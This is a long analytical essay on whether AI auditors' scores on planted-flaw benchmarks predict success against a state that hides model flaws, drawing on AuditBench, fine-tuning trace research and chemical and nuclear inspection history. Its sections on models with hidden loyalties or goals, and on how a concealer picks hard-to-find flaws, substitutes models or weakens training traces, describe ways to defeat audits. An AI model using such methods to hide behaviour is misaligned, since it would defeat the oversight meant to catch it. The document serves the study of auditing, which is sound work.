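# Whether an AI auditor's score on cooperative tests predicts success against a state that hides flaws

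## What a proficiency test measures and what a concealing state changes

In an AI audit, someone other than the developer examines an AI system to find out whether it has dangerous abilities or hidden behaviour, and whether the developer's claims about its safety are true. Without an audit, outsiders who rely on the system would have to take the developer's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* by pointing to other industries, where independent auditors already examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. In their definition, the auditor uses deep access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

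The AI auditor may be a person, a team or another AI agent. It looks for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and hidden behaviours, such as slanting answers towards one country's interests only when the user seems to be a foreign official. The auditor questions the model, reads the records of its training and internal tests, and talks to staff. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the model's answers. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) and its internal activity. An auditor that finds no flaw issues a clean report.

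Audits are harder to rely on across a border. Suppose two governments agree not to deploy models with certain abilities, and auditors inspect the models of one of them, the host state. The rival government has to decide how far to rely on the result. A clean report alone is ambiguous, because it could mean that the model is sound or that the auditor is poor. The obvious remedy is a proficiency certificate, a statement by an accrediting body that the auditor reached a set score on proficiency tests.

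### How a planted flaw yields a score

Nobody knows all the flaws in a real model, so when an auditor finds nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed something. Test builders get round this with a planted flaw, which is a fault or hidden behaviour they put into a test model so that they know what the auditor should find.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 altered versions of an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They checked that each version behaved as intended. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. In each run it proposed up to ten candidate behaviours, and a second language model judged whether any matched the planted one. The agent succeeded in about 37% of runs with ordinary conversation alone,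 and in more than half with the best tools, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts.

This is a cooperative test because the builders wanted to measure the auditor's skill and made no serious effort to defeat it. In an adversarial test, a separate team tries to make the auditor fail, within agreed rules. The difference is one of degree, since the builders of the cooperative test did train the models not to admit the behaviour when asked directly.

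An auditor's score should include both its detection rate, the share of flawed models it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound models it flags. For example, an accrediting body might test an auditor on 100 models, of which 20 have a planted flaw and 80 are sound. If the auditor flags 16 of the flawed models and 8 of the sound ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Neither rate means much without the other, since an auditor that flags every model has a perfect detection rate.

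AuditBench gives a detection rate, 37%, but no false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An agent may offer ten candidates for one true behaviour, so it can be wrong up to nine times and still succeed. This is reasonable for comparing tools, which was the benchmark's purpose, but a government would want to know the false-alarm rate before accusing another of cheating.

The score also depends on chance. An auditor who catches 16 of 20 flaws could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, on the usual 95% interval, and only more test models will narrow that range. So a certificate, read strictly, records roughly what this auditor scored, with these tools and this access, on the kinds of flaws the accrediting body chose to plant, and readers are most likely to forget that the body chose the flaws.

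### Errors and concealed flaws

Some flaws in real models are errors that the developer has not noticed, or has noticed and is not hiding. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but grant it in Swahili because the developer tested mostly in English. Nobody put the flaw where auditors would fail to look, and whether they find it depends on their skill, tools and time.

A concealed flaw is one that somebody knows about, wants to keep and has hidden with the inspector's methods in mind. Because its location depends on how the auditor searches, the test score no longer reliably predicts whether the auditor will find it. Suppose that 15 of the 20 planted flaws show up in ordinary conversation and 5 appear only in rare circumstances. The auditor finds all 15 easy ones and 1 of the 5 hard ones, for a score of 16 out of 20, or 80%. That score is a fair forecast if errors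 in real models come in the same mixture. But a concealing state (a host state that hides a violation or a flaw from inspectors) would choose a hard flaw, and the same auditor, with the same skill, finds only 1 in 5 of those, or 20%. The carry-over is the fraction of the cooperative-test detection rate that remains under concealment, which in this example is 20/80, or a quarter.

The numbers are invented, but Sheshadri and colleagues' agent was uneven in the same way. It reliably spotted flattery and self-promotion, which turn up in nearly every reply, and often missed the secret loyalty, because ordinary prompting did not bring it out at all. A larger test with the same mix of flaws would not help. Two thousand planted flaws would give the average detection rate to within a couple of percentage points, but only for that mix, and a concealing state has no reason to use the same one.

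How well a state can exploit this depends on what it knows about the auditor's methods, and it can probably learn a lot. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and evaluation framework publicly, so a government can download them.

A concealing state can choose the flaw, and it can also change the model and records it shows. It might hand over a different model from the one it uses, or describe three models truthfully and leave out a fourth. This is why correctness, whether what a state declares is true, is distinguished from completeness, whether it has declared everything. If the substituted model is sound, the auditor in the example has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, which is its false-alarm rate, and increasing its detection rate to 100% would not improve that chance.

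The state also decides how long the auditors stay, whether they see weights or only answers, and which tools they may bring. These conditions can greatly affect the result. In one group of AuditBench models, the agent never identified the models' opposition to AI regulation through conversation, but identified it in 88% of runs once it had a tool that reads their internal activity. If the state refuses such a tool, for whatever reason, the auditors lose that improvement.

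Honest hosts also refuse some requests, because developers have trade secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that involve non-public information. Restrictions alone therefore do little to distinguish a concealing state from a cautious one. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Only the highest would let auditors rule out material deception by the audited party, and they judge that level not yet feasible.

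### Accreditation and joint testing in late 2026

Much of this is still hypothetical, because no body appears to certify AI auditors for work between states. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that the field set up an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiered certificates. They also proposed an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. Both proposals concern private auditors of private companies.

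The closest thing to an international testing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

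The network has run three joint exercises, all to study ways of testing AI models. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that the findings of the first concern method and process, not the output of the tests. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages and aimed to build a shared way to test them. The third tested AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to complete a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one group of institutes ran about 1,500 tasks in nine languages on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, while another ran two public cybersecurity benchmarks and varied the settings to see how they affected the results.

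None of this measures an institute's proficiency. The benchmarks in the third exercise gave the models under test tasks to complete, with no planted flaws for the testers to find. One result comes close to a proficiency score, but for a machine. The first group used language models to judge whether an agent had behaved safely, then had people mark the same records. The two judge models disagreed with the human markers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages the models were more lenient. An automated auditor that was similarly lenient would tend to report too few problems.

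By the time the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it had completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's objective, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and log and debug the work. UK AISI's account of the guidance contains nothing about certifying evaluators.

Two American states have passed laws that go further, though these apply only domestically. California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which no unregistered person may sell or conduct a "covered" audit. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), this is an audit of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Auditors must list any certifications they hold, explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, staff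 each audit with people who are collectively competent, and stay independent of the company. The statute contains no skills test, but the agency in charge may adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. The registry must carry a notice that registration is not a state endorsement. The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available, a requirement that would also be useful in inspections between countries. A companion law, SB 813, covers how outside verification organisations may assess AI systems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, described the framework to the trade outlet CIO Dive as a first step towards a system with more required audits.

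Illinois's SB 315, in law since July 2026, is the first US statute to require audits of AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with experts in the safety of such models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards are still forming for AI. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

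The Illinois auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, which is a different question from whether its model has a hidden behaviour. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for that purpose, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require review on its premises. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors tend to lack technical expertise and safety researchers tend to lack audit experience.

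Talks between Washington and Beijing have reached testing methods but not audits. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that after the September 2026 summit, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought an incident notification mechanism was possible but did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went a little further, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

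Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. Neither government has made public any provision for auditors from one country to examine the other's models. Exchanging testing practices would still help careful developers in both countries, but it would also show each government how the other's evaluators search, which could help it hide flaws.

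### The question and three answers to it

If a certificate of this kind existed, how well would an auditor's score on planted flaws predict its chance of finding a flaw that a state has hidden? One view is that finding planted flaws takes a general skill, so a high score also predicts success against a concealing state, though the score has to be adjusted downward. Another is that verification has to assume the host hides things, so the score matters little compared with what inspectors can see and check for themselves. A third is that the certificate holds only under conditions it must state, such as the kind of flaw, the identity of the model and the auditor's access.

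## The view that tested skill carries over

Hiding a flaw rarely makes it easier to find, so an auditor who misses flaws that nobody has hidden will probably miss hidden ones too. On this view, a proficiency test can identify auditors who would almost certainly fail against a state that hides flaws, though passing the test does not guarantee success.

### The argument from necessary skill

Suppose half the auditors who apply for a certificate are strong and half are weak. The strong ones find 80% of planted flaws and 30% of concealed ones, while the weak ones find 30% and 5%. A government that picked an applicant at random would have a 17.5% chance of catching a concealed flaw. Suppose the accrediting body tests each applicant on 20 models with planted flaws and certifies those who find at least 14. About 91% of the strong auditors pass, and about one in 4,000 of the weak ones. A government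 that hired a certified auditor would have a 30% chance of catching a concealed flaw.

In this invented example, skill carries over poorly even for strong auditors, whose detection rate falls by more than half when the flaw is concealed. The certificate is still useful because auditors who score higher on the test also find more concealed flaws. If strong and weak auditors both found 5% of concealed flaws, a government could not use the certificate to judge its chances of finding them. The argument therefore depends on whether the ranking of auditors stays roughly the same when somebody is hiding the flaw.

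Skill on cooperative tests may carry over to a state that hides flaws, because in both settings an auditor has to guess what might be wrong with a model, devise a way to check, and tell a real pattern from an accident. Sam Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks forming the guess is almost all of the work. His example in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) is a model trained to sabotage the training of its successor. The sabotage is relatively easy to confirm once an auditor suspects it. Concealment makes the right guess harder to reach, but auditors who guess well should keep some of their advantage.

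### Scores as a way to improve auditing

Marks mainly argues that scores would help auditing methods improve. Researchers who design model architectures or make systems run faster can measure their success with numbers. Researchers who try to make AI systems behave as intended mostly cannot, so they struggle to recruit newcomers, decide which work deserves more funding, and judge their own projects before publication. They also defer too much to a few prominent people, who may be wrong. He proposes that auditing researchers build tools that raise an AI auditing agent's success rate on a standard set of test models.

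His team at Anthropic had run such an agent many times on the same test, changing only the tools it could use, so they could see how much each tool helped. An accrediting body could do the same, and could tell auditors which methods were worth learning as well as who had passed.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that great science comes from new concepts, whose value nobody can measure on the old scale. Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence that an insight is real, although he accepted that a change in basic concepts could make today's test problems less relevant. Ngo's objection suggests that, in audits between states, a state might hide a kind of flaw that the test builders have not thought of, and no score on their test would show whether auditors could find it.

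Marks has doubts about test models too. When he wrote, he knew of only one high-quality test for open-ended audits, and his team had used it both to tune and to measure their agent. That test came from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which teams at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The model can state the goal but withholds it, and Marks says an auditor can try every available technique on it and still fail. But the teams had trained it on documents that more or less state the goal, so an auditor who gets the model to repeat one has most of the answer. The heavy training had also made the model odd in unrelated ways.

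He thinks it would eventually be "pretty scary" if all the evidence about auditing came from models like this, because researchers might develop methods that work much less well on real ones. He suggests also testing auditors on flaws that were discovered in commercial models, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These tests would be more realistic, but they would not measure how well auditors find deliberately hidden flaws, because OpenAI had not hidden the flattery from inspectors.

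Marks writes about auditing in general and does not discuss rival governments. The claim that a good score should reassure one state about another's models is a reconstruction that combines his argument for measurement with the way treaty bodies already test their laboratories.

### How the chemical weapons body tests laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, sends samples from inspections and alleged attacks to outside laboratories. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state can seek this role, but it must meet an accredited quality standard and keep passing proficiency tests. For each test, one laboratory prepares samples by adding chemicals relevant to the treaty. Participants must identify what the samples contain, and another laboratory marks their reports.

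For the test that ran from October 2024 to March 2025, Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down prepared the samples and a Brazilian army laboratory marked the results. There were eight spiking chemicals and 24 regular participants, and OPCW (2025) gave these grades:

| Grade | Result | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | Identified all eight with sufficient data | 7 |
| B | Identified seven | 5 |
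| C | Identified more than they missed | 6 |
| D | Identified fewer than half | 5 |
| F* | Submitted no report in time | 1 |

A laboratory gets no credit for naming a chemical without adequate supporting data. The Danish laboratory reported four of the eight and got credit for none, and a Nigerian one reported six and got credit for one. This rule is much stricter than the scoring in AuditBench, where Sheshadri and colleagues did not penalise wrong guesses.

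The OPCW's rules on false alarms are stricter still. A laboratory fails the whole test if it reports a single chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed there. Three laboratories failed the fiftieth test for this reason (OPCW, 2022). This strictness makes sense because a wrong result could lead to a government being accused of using chemical weapons. A laboratory that has made an error must also explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can enter the next test.

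For designation, OPCW (2024) requires a laboratory to earn three As, or two As and a B, in its last three consecutive tests. This makes it hard to qualify by luck. If a laboratory's chance of each grade matched the shares in the table, it would meet the standard about 8% of the time. Designated laboratories must normally take part every year, and the OPCW can suspend or withdraw the designation of one that performs badly, which bars it from receiving real samples. The scheme is still running, and OPCW (2026) has published the results of its fifty-eighth test.

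Two features of this scheme would support the view that tested skill carries over. First, rival governments accept a common test, and laboratories from China, India, Pakistan and Russia all earned As on samples that a British defence laboratory had prepared. Second, the pass mark is high enough to deal with part of the problem of hard flaws, because a laboratory with three As has found every chemical in three tests in a row, including the hard ones. The 23 laboratories that submitted reports identified 71% of the spiking chemicals on average, but only seven of them (30%) identified the hardest one, so an average score would greatly overstate their chances against a state that used only that chemical. An AI auditor that had found every flaw in three tests in a row would deserve more confidence than one that scored 80%.

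Laboratory skill also carries over because a chemical gives the same instrument readings whether a test organiser or an army put it in the sample. A state that wants to hide a chemical has to act before the sample is taken, by cleaning the site or keeping inspectors away, and the test does not measure how well inspectors cope with that.

Even the laboratory work may be harder in practice than in the test. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, an older exercise by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, noted that participants at the time received a labelled sample and a labelled clean "blank". A real case would bring three unlabelled containers holding the sample, a control and a blank. The laboratory practised reporting on this harder arrangement, which an accrediting body could adopt without asking anyone to act as a deceptive state.

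### Enriched uranium at Kalaye Electric

Nuclear inspections provide a better precedent, because inspectors used a routine method on a state that was concealing something. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states have declared their nuclear material. Its inspectors wipe surfaces at a site, and laboratories examine the swipes for microscopic uranium particles. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share, so a particle's composition can show whether it has been through an enrichment process. By 2003 the IAEA routinely took such samples at newly declared plants before any nuclear material arrived.

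In February 2003, the IAEA asked Iran about public reports of enrichment work at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran. Iran said the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but had never used nuclear material. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of three reports that year under this title, describes how Iran at first refused a visit and sampling. In March it let inspectors see part of the site but kept them out of one building, saying it was used for storage and no keys were available. Inspectors saw the whole workshop in May, but Iran did not allow sampling until August.

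By then Iran had altered the premises considerably. Its officials said they were turning a storage facility into a laboratory. In its August report, the IAEA warned the changes might make the sampling less accurate. The samples nevertheless contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. The IAEA told Iran this on 16 September. Five weeks later, Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

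The method worked because the evidence was physical and hard to remove. Particles settle where nobody can see them, and repainting a room does not change the composition of those that remain. The state had to remove nearly all of them because the inspectors needed only a few. In a similar case in Syria, the IAEA took samples in 2024 at three places allegedly linked to Deir Ezzor, the site of a suspected reactor. At one of them it found many particles of chemically processed natural uranium, Energy Daily reported, and Syria's new authorities said they could not explain them.

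Ordinary inspection skills mattered in Iran too. In March 2003, inspectors noticed that a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride was lighter than declared. Iran blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kilograms, but the IAEA disputed this on technical grounds. The agency's centrifuge experts also judged that Iran could not have reached the level they saw at its Natanz plant from published information and computer simulations alone, without testing the machines with gas. In November the IAEA reported that Iran had used the missing gas in the Kalaye tests, which confirmed both judgments. Iran's attempt to hide the work gave skilled inspectors more to question. If this happens often, the usual assumption that concealment can only lower an auditor's chances is too pessimistic.

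The inspectors also benefited from data collected elsewhere. When they found undeclared depleted uranium at two other sites, Iran suggested it had come from shielded containers that other countries had supplied. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from those countries and concluded that this was possible. Access to cooperative countries had helped the IAEA avoid a false alarm about an uncooperative one, and collections of AI models with known histories might help auditors in the same way.

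But the Kalaye precedent gives no carry-over rate, because nobody knows how many concealed sites have passed such sampling undetected. In November 2003, the IAEA was also still investigating Iran's claim that the highly enriched uranium particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. Most importantly, inspectors had learned where to look from public reports. By its own later account, Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years, and swipe sampling could not reveal a site that nobody had thought to visit. Inspectors had met the same difficulty with Iraq's hidden programmes.

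### Traces left by fine-tuning

If training a flaw into a model left a mark that was hard to remove, skill at reading such marks would carry over well. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, may leave a mark, and test builders often use it to plant flaws. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a single subject changes a model's internal activity even on text about other subjects.

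The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text unrelated to the planted subject. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads, for the first five words or word fragments. The average difference between the two models' activations showed what the extra training had changed. The researchers then found the words that this difference corresponded to. They also added an amplified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. One model, trained on false facts about baking cakes, responded to a request for a joke with text about a cake-baking method.

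To measure how much this helped an auditor, they gave the results to an AI agent that had to work out the purpose of the extra training. Some of the 33 test models had false beliefs, some gave bad advice and some were keeping a secret word. The agent identified the broad purpose for 82% of the models from the results alone, and for 91% when it could also ask five rounds of questions. An agent that could only question the models identified 39%, even with 50 rounds.

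As with swipe sampling, the auditor does not have to guess the right question or make the model misbehave. The auditor does need access to the activations of both the fine-tuned model and an earlier version. A government inspecting a model that another state built on a freely available one might already have the earlier version. If the state trained the whole model itself, the auditors would have to ask for an earlier version, but they might not need the one from just before the fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues tried a much earlier version on ten test models, from before the developer had trained the model to hold conversations, the agent did about as well.

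The researchers think the mark is a form of overfitting, meaning the model has learned its training examples too closely. If every example is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards cakes. When the researchers cancelled this tendency, the models got worse at predicting the training examples, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

This explanation also suggests when the traces will be missing. They were weaker when the researchers fine-tuned models on more realistic material from a specialist field, and few or none appeared after the kind of broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant. More varied training material also weakened the traces in models with planted false beliefs, until the agent could no longer reliably name the purpose of the training. In some cases the models also absorbed the false beliefs less well,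 so making the traces fainter may make the training less effective. The researchers say that they do not fully understand what produces the traces, and that their scores are noisy because they relied on language models as auditors and graders.

A state's models could lack these marks even if the state did not intend to defeat auditors. A hidden loyalty that came from broad training on many subjects might leave little for this method to find. The state also controls the training, whereas Iran could not change the composition of the particles already in the Kalaye workshop.

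Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for real ones, and advise researchers to mix unrelated data into the training. Accrediting bodies should follow the same advice. Otherwise an auditor could earn a high score largely by detecting traces of how the test models were built, which a state's model may not have.

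## The view that verification must assume a host who hides things

Inspectors at Kalaye Electric knew where to look only because outsiders had published reports about the site. People who draw up arms-control agreements tend to plan for a harder case, in which inspectors get no such help and the host works against them. On this view, an auditor's score on cooperative tests counts for little, because those tests measure performance when nobody is trying to hide anything.

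Recent proposals for verifying agreements about AI assume a host state that hides violations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect well-resourced states to try to subvert the checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count a method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to conceal violations.

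### The detection rate that matters

If the host keeps the agreement, the rival government is safe, so the auditors' skill matters only if the host is cheating, apart from the harm a false alarm would do. The rival government therefore needs to know how likely the auditors are to detect a violation the host is trying to hide, which a cooperative test does not measure.

The chance of detection also affects whether a state cheats at all. Suppose a state would gain 1 unit from a violation that goes unnoticed and lose 4 units if inspectors caught it. If the chance of detection is *p*, its expected gain is (1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 1 − 5*p*, so it can expect to gain from cheating whenever *p* is below 20%. An auditor may find 80% of planted flaws but have only a 10% chance of detecting the method the state would actually use. The state could then expect to gain half a unit by cheating.

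A host that wants to cheat also chooses its method last, after governments have negotiated what inspectors may see. The relevant figure is therefore the lowest detection rate among the methods the host could realistically use, not the average. The most secret method may be too slow or expensive to be worthwhile, so inspectors who force a host to use it can limit cheating even if they never detect it.

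### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of records and inspections, on all their nuclear material. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system failed in Iraq. On a routine visit, an inspector checked whether the material at a facility matched the state's reports, and could go only to "strategic points" that the agency had agreed with the state beforehand.

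At Tuwaitha, a research centre south of Baghdad, Iraq declared two research reactors and a laboratory for making fuel. In PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, part of a training series from a US national laboratory, a former official counts four places that inspectors could enter, including a fuel store, on a site with hundreds of buildings. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium, converted uranium into the forms needed for enrichment, and tested equipment that enriches uranium with powerful magnets. The agency's inspectors came twice a year, in April and November. Another former official points out in PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards* that Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other purposes between visits.

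Iraq properly declared the large quantities of uranium ore concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse them. Meanwhile, it produced more than 100 tons of its own concentrate and fed this to a secret conversion plant. The safeguards agreement did not require Iraq to report how much it was producing, because the material was not yet pure enough to count. Iraq also had no firm obligation to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and several large plants had not reached that point when the 1991 Gulf War began.

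Nothing was wrong with the imported concentrate, so even an inspector who had scored 100% on a test of finding discrepancies in declared stocks would have found no problem with it. The inspectors' training matched the job that governments had given them. According to the second former official, governments assumed that a state which signed the treaty would keep its word, so inspectors did not try to check whether it had a separate secret programme.

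The IAEA could in principle demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but officials had come to see this as a confrontational step that required a compelling case. They may also have assumed that national intelligence services would find any secret plant and tell them. Rosenthal and colleagues note that in the year before the war, some governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for a secret centrifuge programme but did not pass that evidence to the agency. The IAEA recalled afterwards that it had seen press speculation but no hard information. The former official thinks published sources alone contained clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges by the late 1980s. But Iraq built the magnetic equipment almost entirely at home and kept it much more secret. He concludes that the agency could have discovered part of the programme with its existing powers but would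 have needed new ones to find the rest.

Inspectors gained those powers with the ceasefire. A Security Council resolution of April 1991 let them go anywhere without notice, interview anyone, demand documents and use any technology they thought useful. Even so, Iraq's first declaration that month left out its enrichment plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Governments now supplied intelligence. They directed the first team to a site called Tarmiya to look for centrifuges, although the plant used magnets. They guided the second team to places where Iraq was hiding the magnetic equipment, and the sixth to a store of documents about the weapons programme. Iraq said its centrifuge work had taken place at Tuwaitha, and only later confirmed that it had been at Rashdiya, as the IAEA had long believed.

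Most of the improvement seems to have come from access and intelligence. But the agency also changed its expertise at the same time, analysing swipe samples for the first time and recruiting specialists in centrifuges and weapons design, so the Iraqi case cannot show how much skill alone would have achieved. It is still evidence that inspectors can be good at their assigned task and miss a weapons programme in the next building.

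### From correctness to completeness

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement had always given it a duty to check all nuclear material in a state, but in practice inspectors had concentrated on correctness, or whether what the state declared was true. After Iraq, the agency put much more weight on completeness, or whether the state had declared everything. Between 1991 and 1995, its Board of Governors repeatedly confirmed that inspectors must check both.

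The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997, gave them more ways to do so. States that accept it must provide much more information about their nuclear work, and must give inspectors wider access. Most of its provisions, together with an earlier change to the rules on new plants, correspond to something that Iraq had exploited:

| Gap in the old system | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Undeclared buildings at a declared site | Access to every building on the site |
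| Secret plants elsewhere | Access to other places when inspectors have a question or find an inconsistency |
| Ore concentrate too impure to count | Information about, and access to, nuclear material from mines to waste |
| Research and manufacturing without nuclear material | Declarations of such work, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts |
| Unreported imports of nuclear equipment | Reports of exports of specialised nuclear equipment |
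| 180 days' notice of a new plant | Earlier notice, under a separate rule change in 1992 |

The protocol is a compromise, and each state decides whether to accept it. It does not require states to report "dual-use" items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and the IAEA does not systematically verify the export reports. The former official quoted above objects when the press describes the protocol as "anytime, anywhere" access, because it gives inspectors far weaker rights than they had in Iraq after the war.

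The reformed system still cannot prove that nothing is hidden. When a state has carried out the protocol faithfully, the IAEA may conclude that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that it did so for 72 countries at the end of 2020. The conclusion means that inspectors found no sign of undeclared material or activity. Hans Blix, who led the agency until 1997, told the board that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that none existed.

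Baker and colleagues divide the problem of verifying AI agreements in much the same way. Inspectors would have to check that the declared uses of large computing centres comply with the rules and that no undeclared uses exist. An auditor who examines a declared model can help with the first task, but skill at finding planted flaws will not reveal a model in a data centre that the state has not declared. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the specialised chips that AI development requires, because hidden data centres may be hard to detect and only a few companies make the chips. The host does not control this kind of accounting, and a similar method exposed Iraq's largest biological weapons plant.

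### Growth medium at Al Hakam

After the war, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to remove Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq admitted only to a ten-person programme of military research on bacteria at a site called Salman Pak. It described another site, Al Hakam, as a factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed made of microbes. By Iraq's later count, which UNSCOM had yet to verify, staff at Al Hakam had produced about 8,400 litres of anthrax and 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin in 1990 alone.

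Inspectors visited the plant from 1991, so they did not have the IAEA's old problem of being unable to enter the right building. But the tanks that grow microbes for feed can also grow bacteria for weapons, and production had stopped, so what the inspectors could see was compatible with Iraq's story.

Experts relying on judgement alone disagreed. Guthrie and Perry Robinson (2007), in *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare*, summarise an account by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official, of a 21-member team that visited 30 sites in April 1994. Trevan recalled that the team's internal report ruled out weapons production at Al Hakam because the plant lacked proper containment equipment to keep dangerous organisms from escaping. The report also concluded that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological work. Some of the inspectors, and UNSCOM's own analysts, were furious. If Trevan is right,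 the team probably assumed that Iraq would insist on worker protections it was willing to do without.

In autumn 1994, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM's analysts tried another method, a "material balance" of equipment and growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria. A material balance compares what a state acquired with what it has used legitimately and what remains in store. UNSCOM published the figures in April 1995 in the UN Security Council's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation*.

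In 1988, an Iraqi state purchasing body imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, supposedly for hospital laboratories. Iraq's own declarations put hospital use at less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once open. The order left out the types hospitals use most but included types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin.

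UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the medium still in store, which left 17 tonnes to explain. Hospitals would have needed less than 1.4 tonnes of this shipment, even if it had supplied everything they used from 1988 to 1994. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to hospitals in the provinces, where rioters destroyed both the medium and the records after the war. But it had sent none to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and had not replaced the supposed losses, although it still had plenty of the same medium in good condition. Iraq produced documents to support part of this story, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

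Iraq also denied trying to order particularly virulent strains of anthrax, but the potential supplier confirmed the attempt. UNSCOM found that Iraq had falsified a certificate for a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, by claiming that the fermenter would go to a different site. These records were harder for Iraq to control than anything at Al Hakam, because other people held copies.

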